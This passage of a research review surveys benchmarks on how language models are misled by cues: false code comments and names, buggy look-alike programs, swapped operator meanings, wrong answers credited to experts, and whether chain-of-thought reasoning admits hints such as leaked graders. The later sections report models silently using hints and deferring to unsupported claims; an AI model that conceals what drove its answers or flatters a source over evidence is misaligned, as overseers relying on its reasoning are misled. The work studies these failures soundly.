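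A few of QwQ-32B's failures fit neither category of error. On the program with the hint of 12, it worked out the correct answer of −1, noticed the comment, and tried to find a reading of the code that would give 12. It then rechecked its work repeatedly and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. It ran past 32,000 tokens in this way on 4 of the 479 questions. An accuracy score would count such a reply as wrong, though the model had found the right answer and never settled on the cue answer.

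Telling models to ignore the comments helped mainly when they also reasoned in writing. On the human-written programs, DeepSeek-V3 with chain of thought scored 92% without false comments and 70% with them, and the instruction raised the lower score to 82%. When the model answered directly, the instruction raised its score only from 40% to 42%.

### No name or a false name

CodeCrash includes versions of programs with meaningless names, but none with false names. When models answered directly, meaningless names lowered scores by 2.4 points on programs whose main function was already called `f`, and by 8.2 points on programs that originally had informative function names. When a false name replaces an informative one, some of the drop in score may therefore come from losing the informative name.

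Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in *When Names Disappear*. When they obfuscated the names, accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 86% to 76% on ClassEval, a set of longer programs with descriptive names, and from 85% to 71% on LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming puzzles. The LiveCodeBench result surprised the researchers because the variables in those solutions usually have names of only one or two letters. They suggest that names help models recall programs memorised in training. Function names could also explain the drop. One of the puzzle solutions is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which describes most of what the function does.

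Errors on code with obfuscated names can't be sorted by whether they follow the cue, because a meaningless name doesn't predict any particular wrong answer. The drop in performance also isn't always a failure of reasoning. When researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a program, it recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but with the names obfuscated it described updates to a grid line by line. The names had carried information about the program's purpose that was hard to recover from the code alone.

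*When Names Disappear* also describes a set of false names, such as `compute_max` for a function that computes a sum. A direct comparison of meaningless and false names comes from Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*. They gave seven small models 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked through in an earlier study. The table shows how often the three strongest models and the students predicted the output correctly:

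| | Original names | Meaningless names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 23% | 12% |
| Students: beginners | 34% | 27% | 26% |
| Students: intermediate | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Students: experts | 40% | 44% | 56% |

The first two models did about as well with meaningless names as with the original ones, but lost 10 to 12 points when the names were false. This partly answers the objection that renamed code might just be unfamiliar, since meaningless names also make code look unfamiliar. The other four models never scored above 14%, so their results show little about the effect of names.

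The models' scores are averages over 21 kinds of prompt, some designed to distract the model or limit the length of its answer, so they understate what the models could do under normal conditions. The scores also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the wrong answers matched what the false names suggested.

The students' results are harder to interpret. Beginners did worse without informative names, and false names did not lower their scores further. Experts scored highest with false names, which the researchers take as a sign that experts rely on the structure of the code. But someone who ignored names should score the same in all three conditions, not 15 points higher with false names. With 50 students divided into three groups, the experts' higher score may well be due to chance.

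### Models from 2025

Stronger models handle code with false comments much better than weaker models do. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the CodeCrash edits to a new collection of programming problems and tested models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last three columns show the relative change in accuracy. All the models except GPT-4.1 reasoned before answering.

| | Accuracy on unedited code | False comments | False print statements | Wrong hints |
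|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |

GPT-5, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B scored within two points of each other on unedited code, but false comments had no effect on GPT-5's accuracy and reduced Qwen3-235B's by more than a quarter. Reasoning before answering is evidently not enough by itself to prevent this loss, though the models that answered directly generally lost more.

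The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't extend to false function names, because Gao and colleagues masked the function names in their problems. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones, which have almost no room to improve on this test. A model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors to sort, so testing whether a false name or comment can still mislead the strongest models would require longer or harder programs.

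## Programs that look familiar but behave differently

Code can mislead a model even when its names and comments are accurate. When a program closely resembles a standard one, the model may overlook the line that differs and predict the standard program's output. Here the cue is the model's learned expectation about what such code does, and the cue answer is the output that fits this expectation. Testers can't remove the expectation the way they can rename a function, but they can write programs that violate it.

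### Buggy solutions to well-known exercises

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, an early study of this kind, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) had several open coding models solve programming exercises and studied the wrong solutions that still passed some mild checks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, a wrong solution had to pass at least 10% of the tests to be included. The researchers call such programs counterfeits.

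One such program, a function called `correct_bracketing`, is supposed to check whether the brackets in a string match. Most of it is an ordinary solution. It goes through the string from left to right, adding 1 to a count for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It returns False if the count ever drops below zero, and otherwise returns True only if the count ends at zero. But an extra check at the start returns False for any string containing a closing bracket, so the function returns False for "()", where a correct program returns True. GPT-4 correctly identified the closing bracket in the string but wrote that the check didn't apply, because the bracket came after an opening one. The code contains no such exception, though it would be a sensible rule for matching brackets.

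The researchers removed the problem descriptions, gave each model a program and an input, and asked for the output. They told models in the prompt to report what the code does even if the code is wrong, and one of the worked examples they included was a function called `add_one` that adds 2.

A counterfeit gives the right output for some inputs, so Gu and colleagues divided the items into two groups. *Test-passing* items, on which the counterfeit returns what a correct program would, are non-diagnostic. For example, both versions of the bracket function return False for "(". On *test-failing* items, such as "()", the two outputs differ, so the model's answer can show which program it in effect ran.

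Models predicted the output of buggy programs much better when the program passed the test than when it failed. All the programs had bugs, so the gap can't be explained by bugs making code harder to read. But inputs that expose a bug may also be harder to trace. The researchers therefore counted how often a model answered a test-failing item with the output a correct program would give. Models other than GPT-4 did this frequently, in some cases more often than they gave the right answer. GPT-4 did it less often.

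Some of these matches are weak evidence. The bracket function can return only True or False, so any wrong prediction matches the correct program's output, as with the two labels in HANS. Gu and colleagues combined such functions with others that return numbers, strings or lists, where a match is much less likely to be an accident. They also left the function names in place, so a model that answered True for "()" may have relied on the name `correct_bracketing` rather than the familiar look of the code.

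The models did no worse on counterfeits they had written themselves than on those written by other models, so whatever misled them was evidently not specific to one model's coding style.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Testers can also keep the program free of bugs and change the programming language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. The benchmark uses a miniature version of C without functions, so models have no function names to rely on. Each prompt contains a program and formal rules that define what every symbol does, and the model must give the final value of every variable.

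The benchmark changes the rules in two ways. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators: + with -, * with /, < with >, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The other replaces operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that models have rarely encountered. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the supplied rules and assume they are correct.

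Suppose a model has to evaluate 6 * 2 + 1 under the exchanged meanings. The expression now means 6 / 2 - 1, which is 2. Wrong answers can reveal which meanings the model used:

| Answer | What produces it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both new meanings (correct) |
| 13 | Both old meanings: 6 × 2 + 1 |
| 11 | Only the new meaning of +: 6 × 2 − 1 |
| 4 | Only the new meaning of *: 6 ÷ 2 + 1 |
| Any other number | An error that none of these combinations predicts |

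For a model that gives every symbol its usual meaning, the cue answer is 13. An answer of 11 or 4 suggests that the model learned one symbol's new meaning but used the other's old one, so testers should count these answers separately.

Some expressions cannot separate these cases. For example, 7 * 1 + 0 equals 7 under both the old and the new meanings. For 4 * 1 + 3, a model that learns only the new meaning of + will still get the right answer, 1, because multiplying by 1 and dividing by 1 give the same result.

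### Results by model and program type

The table shows how often models got every variable right in 162 short programs written by people, with a median length of 19 lines.

| | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 29% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
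| QwQ-32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, handled both changes almost perfectly, so it could follow redefined operators. Newer models have since replaced it.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also used longer programs. A language model had translated some of them from C++ (median 106 lines), and a random program generator had produced the others (median 794 lines). They ran the three strongest models on these:

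| | Translated: usual | Translated: swapped | Translated: unfamiliar | Random: usual | Random: swapped | Random: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 31% | 61% | 16% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 76% | 86% | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 91% | 69% | 26% | 49% |

Both tables use rules written in a notation called K. The researchers also wrote the rules in a more detailed notation, in which each rule describes one tiny step of a calculation. With usual meanings, QwQ-32B scored 98% on the short programs in both notations. With swapped meanings, it scored 71% in K and only 7% in the detailed notation. For o3-mini, the detailed notation raised the score from 41% to 63%. How well a model handles swapped operators therefore depends partly on how the rules are written.

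### Why lower accuracy is not enough

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude from the falls in accuracy that models often rely on the meanings they learned in training, but a model could also lose accuracy by making more mistakes when it applies the new meanings. Small differences in accuracy per operation compound over a program. A model that gets each operation right 99% of the time will complete 20 operations without an error about 82% of the time. At 95% per operation, that drops to about 36%.

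Counting the wrong answers that match the usual meanings, such as 13, would help settle the question, but neither the paper nor its appendices report that count. The appendices do give the share of variables that models got right. Under swapped meanings, Llama 3.3 with chain of thought got 33% of the variables right but only 3% of whole programs. The 33% doesn't show which meanings the model followed, because many variables have the same value under both sets of meanings. A variable that is set to 8 and never changed is still 8 if the meaning of + changes.

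Testers could easily produce the missing count by running each program under the usual rules and recording the result as the cue answer. One of the short programs adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8, which gives 18. Its loop runs while `i <= r`, with `i` starting at 3 and `r` set to 8. In the swapped language, the same condition is written `i >= r`. A model that reads this in the usual way will skip the loop and answer 0.

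The example assumes that the researchers rewrote the programs to suit the swapped rules, but their paper is inconsistent about this. Its overview of the method refers to transformed programs, but a later passage describes the programs as identical. If the text stayed the same, `i <= r` would mean that `i` is at least `r` under the swapped rules, so 0 would be correct and 18 would be the cue answer. Accuracy would also be harder to interpret, because the program would do much less computation under the swapped rules than under the original ones. A follow-up study by the same group describes programs with swapped symbols, which makes rewriting more likely here too.

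The unfamiliar symbols are a partial control. Like the swapped symbols, they force a model to look up new meanings, but they have no usual meaning of their own, and they replace keywords such as `while` as well as operators. Llama 3.3 with chain of thought scored 56% with unfamiliar symbols and 3% with swapped ones. If looking up meanings were the only difficulty, it should have done at least as badly with the unfamiliar symbols. Chain of thought had raised its score with unfamiliar symbols from 12% but did not help with swapped ones. Ordinary slips don't explain this well, because a model that traces programs more accurately should make fewer of them in both conditions.

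Most models could also read the rules. In a preliminary test, they matched formal rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the rules swapped the meanings of operators.

On the random programs, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 37 points with swapped meanings and by 28 points in the control, which used unfamiliar symbols. Most of the 37-point loss may therefore come from the difficulty of applying any new rules to a program hundreds of lines long. On the short programs, the losses were 20 and 5 points respectively, so the old meanings probably account for most of the 20-point loss.

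The control is only partial because the conditions differ in other ways. The rare letters take several tokens each, which lengthens the prompt. When the researchers used symbols that take one token each, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse, so prompt length doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least for that model. Strange letters also make it obvious that the language is new, which may lead a model to rely more on the stated rules. And a model might treat the rule that + means subtraction as a misprint and add anyway, giving the cue answer without having overlooked the rule.

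Some failures have little to do with old meanings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to use the K rules and list every rule it applied and every intermediate state, it got the complete record right for 25% of the short programs in each of the three conditions.

### Valid program or error

In the follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a simpler task, which they call PrEx. The models had to decide whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error, and name the rule behind any error. The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and an undeclared variable. A model that always answered "valid" would score about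 17%.

The study covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for the three strongest, with rules in K:

| | Short: usual | Short: swapped | Short: unfamiliar | Random: usual | Random: swapped | Random: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 89% | 58% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with chain of thought | 99% | 79% | 91% | 88% | 54% | 66% |
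| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with chain of thought | 99% | 81% | 72% | 73% | 48% | 24% |

On the translated programs, these models scored 95% to 98% with usual meanings, 75% to 78% with swapped meanings and 52% to 92% with unfamiliar symbols.

When the DeepSeek model had to work out final values for the short programs, unfamiliar symbols lowered its score by 21 points and swapped meanings lowered it by 72. On PrEx, unfamiliar symbols lowered its score by only 1 point, but swapped meanings still lowered it by 22. PrEx's simpler question removed nearly all the difficulty of learning new symbols, while familiar symbols with swapped meanings still misled the model.

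Few of the items can reveal reliance on old meanings, so a loss of 22 points may not mean that the reliance is mild. In the swapped language, the symbol for division is *, so a division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`. A model that treats this as multiplication will find no fault and answer "valid", which is the cue answer. The other four faults involve `break`, `continue`, % and variable declarations, none of which the swap changes. On most of those items, a model can follow the old meanings and still be right.

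Divisions by zero make up one sixth of the items. A model that always followed the old meanings would miss nearly all of them, and its score would drop from 99% to about 83%. It would lose a few more points on items where the old meanings made it skip a loop that contained the fault. The three models scored between 77% and 81%, which is about what complete reliance on the old meanings would produce. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on divisions by zero fell when the meanings were swapped, but they don't report how many of the wrong answers on those items were "valid".

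Across all models and both notations, unfamiliar symbols caused a median loss of 32 points on the short programs, compared with 19 for swapped meanings. PLSemanticsBench found the opposite pattern. The results probably differ because the unfamiliar symbols also replace `break`, `continue` and %, which makes most of the faults harder to recognise, while the swap mainly disguises one of them. The size of a loss therefore depends on which symbols the questions involve as well as on how strongly a model relies on the old meanings.

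The most common error the three strongest models made on the short programs was calling a faulty program valid. The DeepSeek model did this 549 times across all conditions and both notations. That total includes both disguised divisions by zero and faults the model missed. Comparing the model's "valid" answers on the division items under the usual and swapped meanings would distinguish the two.

Other failures were clearly unrelated to old meanings. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. PrEx counts that answer as wrong.

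## Multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer credited to a source

A sentence like "A subject expert chose option B" states its cue answer outright, whereas testers have to work out which output a misleading function name suggests. In their September 2026 audit, *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Manikandan Ravikiran and Siddharth Vohra used such sentences to measure how often an unsupported claim makes a model give up a correct answer.

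They took 1,000 English questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark whose questions mostly have ten options. They took another 1,000 each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from IndicMMLU-Pro, its counterpart for Indian languages. For each question they picked one wrong option, X, at random. Each model then answered 11 versions of the question:

- the question alone (the neutral item)
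- the question with a filler sentence saying that it came from an evaluation set
- four versions saying that a subject expert, most people, another AI assistant or a student picked X
- three versions saying that a source picked X and is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time
- two versions saying that an expert or most people picked the correct option (aligned items)

The added sentence comes just before the instruction to reply with a single letter. With five languages and four models, this produced 220,000 answers.

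### The same wrong option for every source

Some wrong options are much more tempting than others. One question asks for "Leo is taller than Cathy" in logical notation, where Txy means that x is taller than y. The correct answer is Tlc, and the wrong answer credited to the source was Tcl, which only reverses the names. If Tcl had been credited to the expert and an unrelated formula to the AI assistant, a model might have followed the expert more often just because Tcl is easier to believe. The audit credited Tcl to both. GPT-5.4 kept its correct answer when the AI assistant was the source and switched when the expert was, so the option itself can't explain the difference.

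Even with the option fixed, the sentences differ in more than their source, because the student "guessed" X while the other sources "chose" it, and each source appears in only one wording. The fairest comparison is between the expert and the majority, since both "chose" X. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) changed only the person's title in an otherwise fixed sentence. This made a large difference for at least one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On medical exam questions, its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, 3 points for a third-year student, 9 for a chief resident and 36 for a board-certified physician.

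### Raw and conditioned rates

The simplest score is the raw adoption rate:

raw rate = answers that match X / all valid answers

To set aside errors that a model might have made anyway, Ravikiran and Vohra prefer a neutral-conditioned rate, which applies the same formula only to questions that the model answered correctly without a cue. Both rates leave out invalid replies, such as refusals to pick a letter. These are the results for the four versions that credit X to an expert, a majority, an AI assistant or a student:

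| | Correct without a cue | Raw rate | Conditioned rate | Invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 21.4% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 20.8% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4% | 33.6% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 47.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 initially answered 46% of questions correctly and switched to X on 10.1% of those, or 4.6% of all questions. The other 16.8 points of its raw rate come from questions it had already got wrong. GPT-5.4 looks slightly easier to mislead than Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the raw rate but harder to mislead by the conditioned rate, though Claude's many invalid replies make the second comparison less certain.

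The conditioned rate also misses some of the cue's influence. Because X is a random wrong option, a model that gets a ten-option question wrong should land on X about one time in nine, or 11%. GPT-5.4 chose X on about 31% of the questions it had missed. The cue therefore seems to have moved it from one wrong answer to another fairly often, and the conditioned rate ignores those moves. (A later section compares this rate with other scores.)

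### Experts, majorities and stated accuracy

Over all four models, the conditioned rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. The rates for each model and source were:

| | Expert | Majority | Another AI | Student | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
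| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Every model followed the expert most often, but the order of the other sources varied. Qwen followed a student's guess almost as often as an expert's choice. The models also responded differently to a source's stated accuracy. Of the three sources with a stated accuracy, Gemma almost never followed the one described as correct 20% of the time and usually followed the one described as correct 90% of the time, while Qwen followed all three about equally often.

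Rates also differ between the English and Indian-language benchmarks. Claude's was 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil, whereas GPT-5.4's was 11.2% in English and 5.9% in Telugu. These differences can't be attributed to language, because the benchmarks aren't translations of each other and the Indian-language questions were harder for the models (48% correct without a cue, against 62% in English).

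All four models now have successors, but newer models still show the tendency. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on MMLU-Pro with GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. These models also gave up correct answers, more readily for a credible outside source than for the user's opinion.

### Random switches, lucky guesses and missing reasoning

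Some models might switch to X after any added sentence. The filler version could show how often this happens, but Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how many correct answers changed to X after the filler. Overall accuracy was about the same with the filler (49.9%) as without it (49.2%), but this doesn't rule out such changes, because other answers could have changed from wrong to correct.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did measure such a floor, using trivia questions that models answered in their own words. An irrelevant factual note changed between 0% and 2.9% of correct answers to the wrong answer being tested, depending on the model. A note crediting that wrong answer to a "verified source" changed 45% to 88% in seven of eight models. If the floor in the multiple-choice audit is similar, it hardly affects the 41.1% found when the wrong answer was credited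 to experts, but it could account for all of Claude's 1.3% when the wrong answer was credited to another AI.

A correct first answer may also be a guess. Suppose GPT-5.4 can reliably answer 40% of the questions and guesses among ten options on the rest. It would guess right on another 6%, which gives its actual score of 46%. About 13% of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and it could reach a conditioned rate of 10.1% by changing only lucky guesses. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 8% lucky guesses, far too few to explain why it followed the expert 66% of the time.

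Harder questions did produce more switching. The conditioned rate was 6.6% on English questions that all three other models answered correctly and about 28% on those that all three missed. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, report more direct evidence that uncertainty matters. They asked ten models each of 240 moral questions 21 times, and later had a user state the opposite view. They subtracted how often the answer changed without the user's statement. The remaining effect was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers had been split than on those where they had been unanimous. But uncertainty didn't explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points on questions it had answered the same way every time.

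The audit also turned off extended reasoning where possible. One question asks for a numerical solution to a differential equation, which is hard to work out in a one-letter reply. Qwen gave the correct value, then switched to X when a student had guessed it. With room to do the calculation, it might have kept its answer. Mammen and colleagues tested models built for reasoning and found them about as easy to mislead as others, but they read the answers directly from the models' probabilities for each letter, so those models didn't get to reason either. (Whether models that do reason mention such cues is the subject of the next section.)

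### When trusting an expert is reasonable

An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that is less accurate than the expert should often adopt it. The models had no information showing that the testers had invented the claim. So a switch to X is an error by the answer key, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model used a shortcut. The model may have been uncertain of its own answer and reasonably given the claim more weight.

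The audit's own figures partly support this objection. The models scored 84.9% when the expert picked the correct option, 30.0% when the expert picked X, and 49.9% with the filler. If an expert is right a fraction *p* of the time, the models' accuracy will be 84.9*p* + 30.0(1 − *p*), which exceeds 49.9 once *p* is above about 0.36. The models would therefore benefit from an expert who was right only four times in ten. Real experts would probably have to be right more often than that for the models to benefit, since their mistakes tend to fall on hard questions and tempting options, while X is random.

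Ravikiran and Vohra largely accept the objection. They say their rate measures how unstable an answer is and doesn't show that deferring is irrational. They write that judging whether it is irrational would also require the model's confidence, the source's verified competence and evidence about the particular task. They claim only that a statement with no reasons or citation can outweigh an answer that the model had given correctly. They also suggest letting models express uncertainty or ask for evidence, which a one-letter reply rules out.

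Confidence and source accuracy can be combined in a formula. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive how far a rational model should move. If a source is correct with probability *r* and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, then on a question with *k* options its claim should multiply the odds of the named option against any other by

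(*k* − 1) × *r* / (1 − *r*)

With ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time multiplies the odds of its credited answer, X, against the model's answer by 2.25, and one that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 81. If a model is 50% confident in its answer and spreads the rest evenly, each of the other nine options gets about 5.6%. The weaker source raises X's weight from 5.6 to 12.5, against 50 for the model's answer, so the model should keep its answer. The stronger source raises X's weight to 450, so the model should switch. When the remaining confidence is spread evenly like this, the model should follow the source if the source is more likely to be right than the model is.

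By this standard, Gemma's jump from 1.3% to 58.6% is in the right direction. GPT-5.4's low, flat rates would make sense if it was either nearly certain or guessing, but they would also appear if it ignored the stated accuracy. Qwen's pattern is hard to defend, because it should follow a source that is right 20% of the time only when it is less than 20% confident, and should then follow the 90% source on many more questions.

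Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with this formula more directly. They had two small models reason in writing and then answer each four-option question at least 200 times with and without a hint, to estimate how much the hint changed their answers. Under the formula, raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of its answer by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also became more likely to choose the answers of a source described as never right, which no amount of uncertainty can justify.

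Another test is to ask the model about the suggested answer separately. Kawada and Kellis did this with puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Models that correctly rejected a proposed solution on its own still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. A violated condition proves a solution wrong, so in these cases the models accepted the solution despite conclusive evidence against it that they could recognise.

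A test that uses only wrong claims can't show that a model defers sensibly, because a model that ignored every source would get a perfect score. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. They included questions that models had first got wrong, then credited the correct answer to a user or a credible source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also accepted a credible source's suggestions much less often (27% against 98%), including when they would have corrected a mistake.

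A fuller test would specify how reliable the source is and the penalties for errors and for checking, so that testers can calculate the best decision. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 simulated collaborations this way, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help a partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of them (97%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%. One of Claude Sonnet 5's common errors was trusting its partner too little. It checked the partner's work in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worthwhile.

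## Whether written reasoning admits the cue

When a model in the multiple-choice audit switched to an option credited to an expert, it replied with a single letter and gave no reason for the switch. Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer. If that text included "the expert chose B, so I'll answer B", a reader could tell that the error came from the cue rather than a slip in the working, without running a second test. This works only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. Faithfulness also matters for safety, because some developers rely on other models to read the reasoning and catch misbehaviour.

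### First an effect, then a mention

To check whether a model's reasoning is faithful, testers ask each question with and without a cue and keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. They then check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the cue.

Checking whether a model's written reasoning admits a cue is of little use without first checking whether the cue changed the answer. Suppose a model answers C whether or not the prompt says that an expert chose B. Its reasoning may be complete even if it never mentions the expert, because the expert's choice made no difference to the answer.

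Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some features were patterns in the answers' positions, and others credited an answer to an authority. The features systematically swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

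A response to a question with a misleading cue can fall into four groups:

| | Reasoning mentions the cue | Reasoning doesn't mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Model switches to the cue answer | The reasoning discloses a probable influence. The mention doesn't prove that the cue decided the answer. | The reasoning probably omits an influence, unless the switch happened by chance. The omission doesn't show an intent to hide anything. |
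| Model resists the cue | The model noticed the cue, and the text may explain why it rejected it. | The cue may have had no effect, or the model may have rejected it without comment. The response is little evidence either way. |

How often a model switches its answer without mentioning the cue depends on the cue. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence to multiple-choice questions. The sentence either asserted without support that a wrong option was right or gave an invented clinical claim in its favour. The table covers the final responses to 1,153 questions. R1-14B is a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

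| | Bare answer: silent responses | Share of these that followed the cue | False evidence: silent responses | Share of these that followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 73% | 88% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 72% | 54% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 61% | 52% | 2% |

GPT-5.4 didn't mention the false evidence in about half of its responses, but almost none of those responses had followed it. When the cue was a bare answer, most of its silent responses had. (A few would have chosen that option anyway.)

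Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A response that repeats an invented finding counts as mentioning the cue, even if it presents the finding as a fact about the patient and doesn't say where it came from. When the cue is only an asserted answer, there is no finding to repeat, so a response has to refer to the assertion itself to count.

### Six hints and a correction for chance

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the two-step test to models built to reason at length. They used questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each prompt contained one of six hints pointing to an option X:

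| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is X and asks for the model's view |
| Earlier answer | A scripted earlier reply in which the model chose X |
| Visual marker | Ten worked examples with a black square beside the chosen option, then a square beside X |
| Metadata | A tag before the question that lists X as the answer |
| Leaked grader | Code that accepts only X |
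| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer is X |

When a hint had influenced them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made a model use such hints more often, but the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

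These rates include a correction for chance. A model may change its answer when asked the same question again, and some of those changes will be to the hinted option. The correction assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. Suppose testers add a hint to 100 four-option questions, and 20 answers move to the hinted option while 4 move to each of the other two. Then about 4 of the 20 changes are probably due to chance. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 8 of the 20, the raw disclosure rate is 40%, but it is 50% among the 16 that the hint probably caused.

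An even spread is a reasonable assumption when the hint points to a randomly chosen wrong option. It fails when the hint is correct, because a model that tries again is more likely to find the right answer than any particular wrong one. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a rerun of the experiment on 30 models, found that models sometimes solved such questions without the hint when asked several more times. Counting those cases as silent use of a hint makes the models look less faithful than they are.

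### Why the published rates differ

Young tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, worded differently. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and disclosed the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size didn't predict the rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure.

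Young suggests three reasons for the higher figure: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the two studies used different standards of disclosure. Young's own data show how much the standard matters. One method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The other had a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether, according to the reasoning, the answer depended on the hint.

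| Hint | Disclosure by phrase search and panel | Disclosure by single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 69% | 36% |
| Expert's opinion | 97% | 54% |
| Metadata | 60% | 70% |
| Leaked grading key | 81% | 78% |
| Unauthorised access | 88% | 79% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the expert, but the judge found that only about half of the texts used the expert's opinion to reach the answer. Both figures are defensible because they measure different things. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that a single disclosure rate isn't an objective property of a model.

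The 30-model rerun found the same sensitivity. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 seemed far more faithful than in the original study. With the older Claude 3 Opus, the result was close to the original 39%. (R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than in the original study, for reasons the rerun couldn't explain.)

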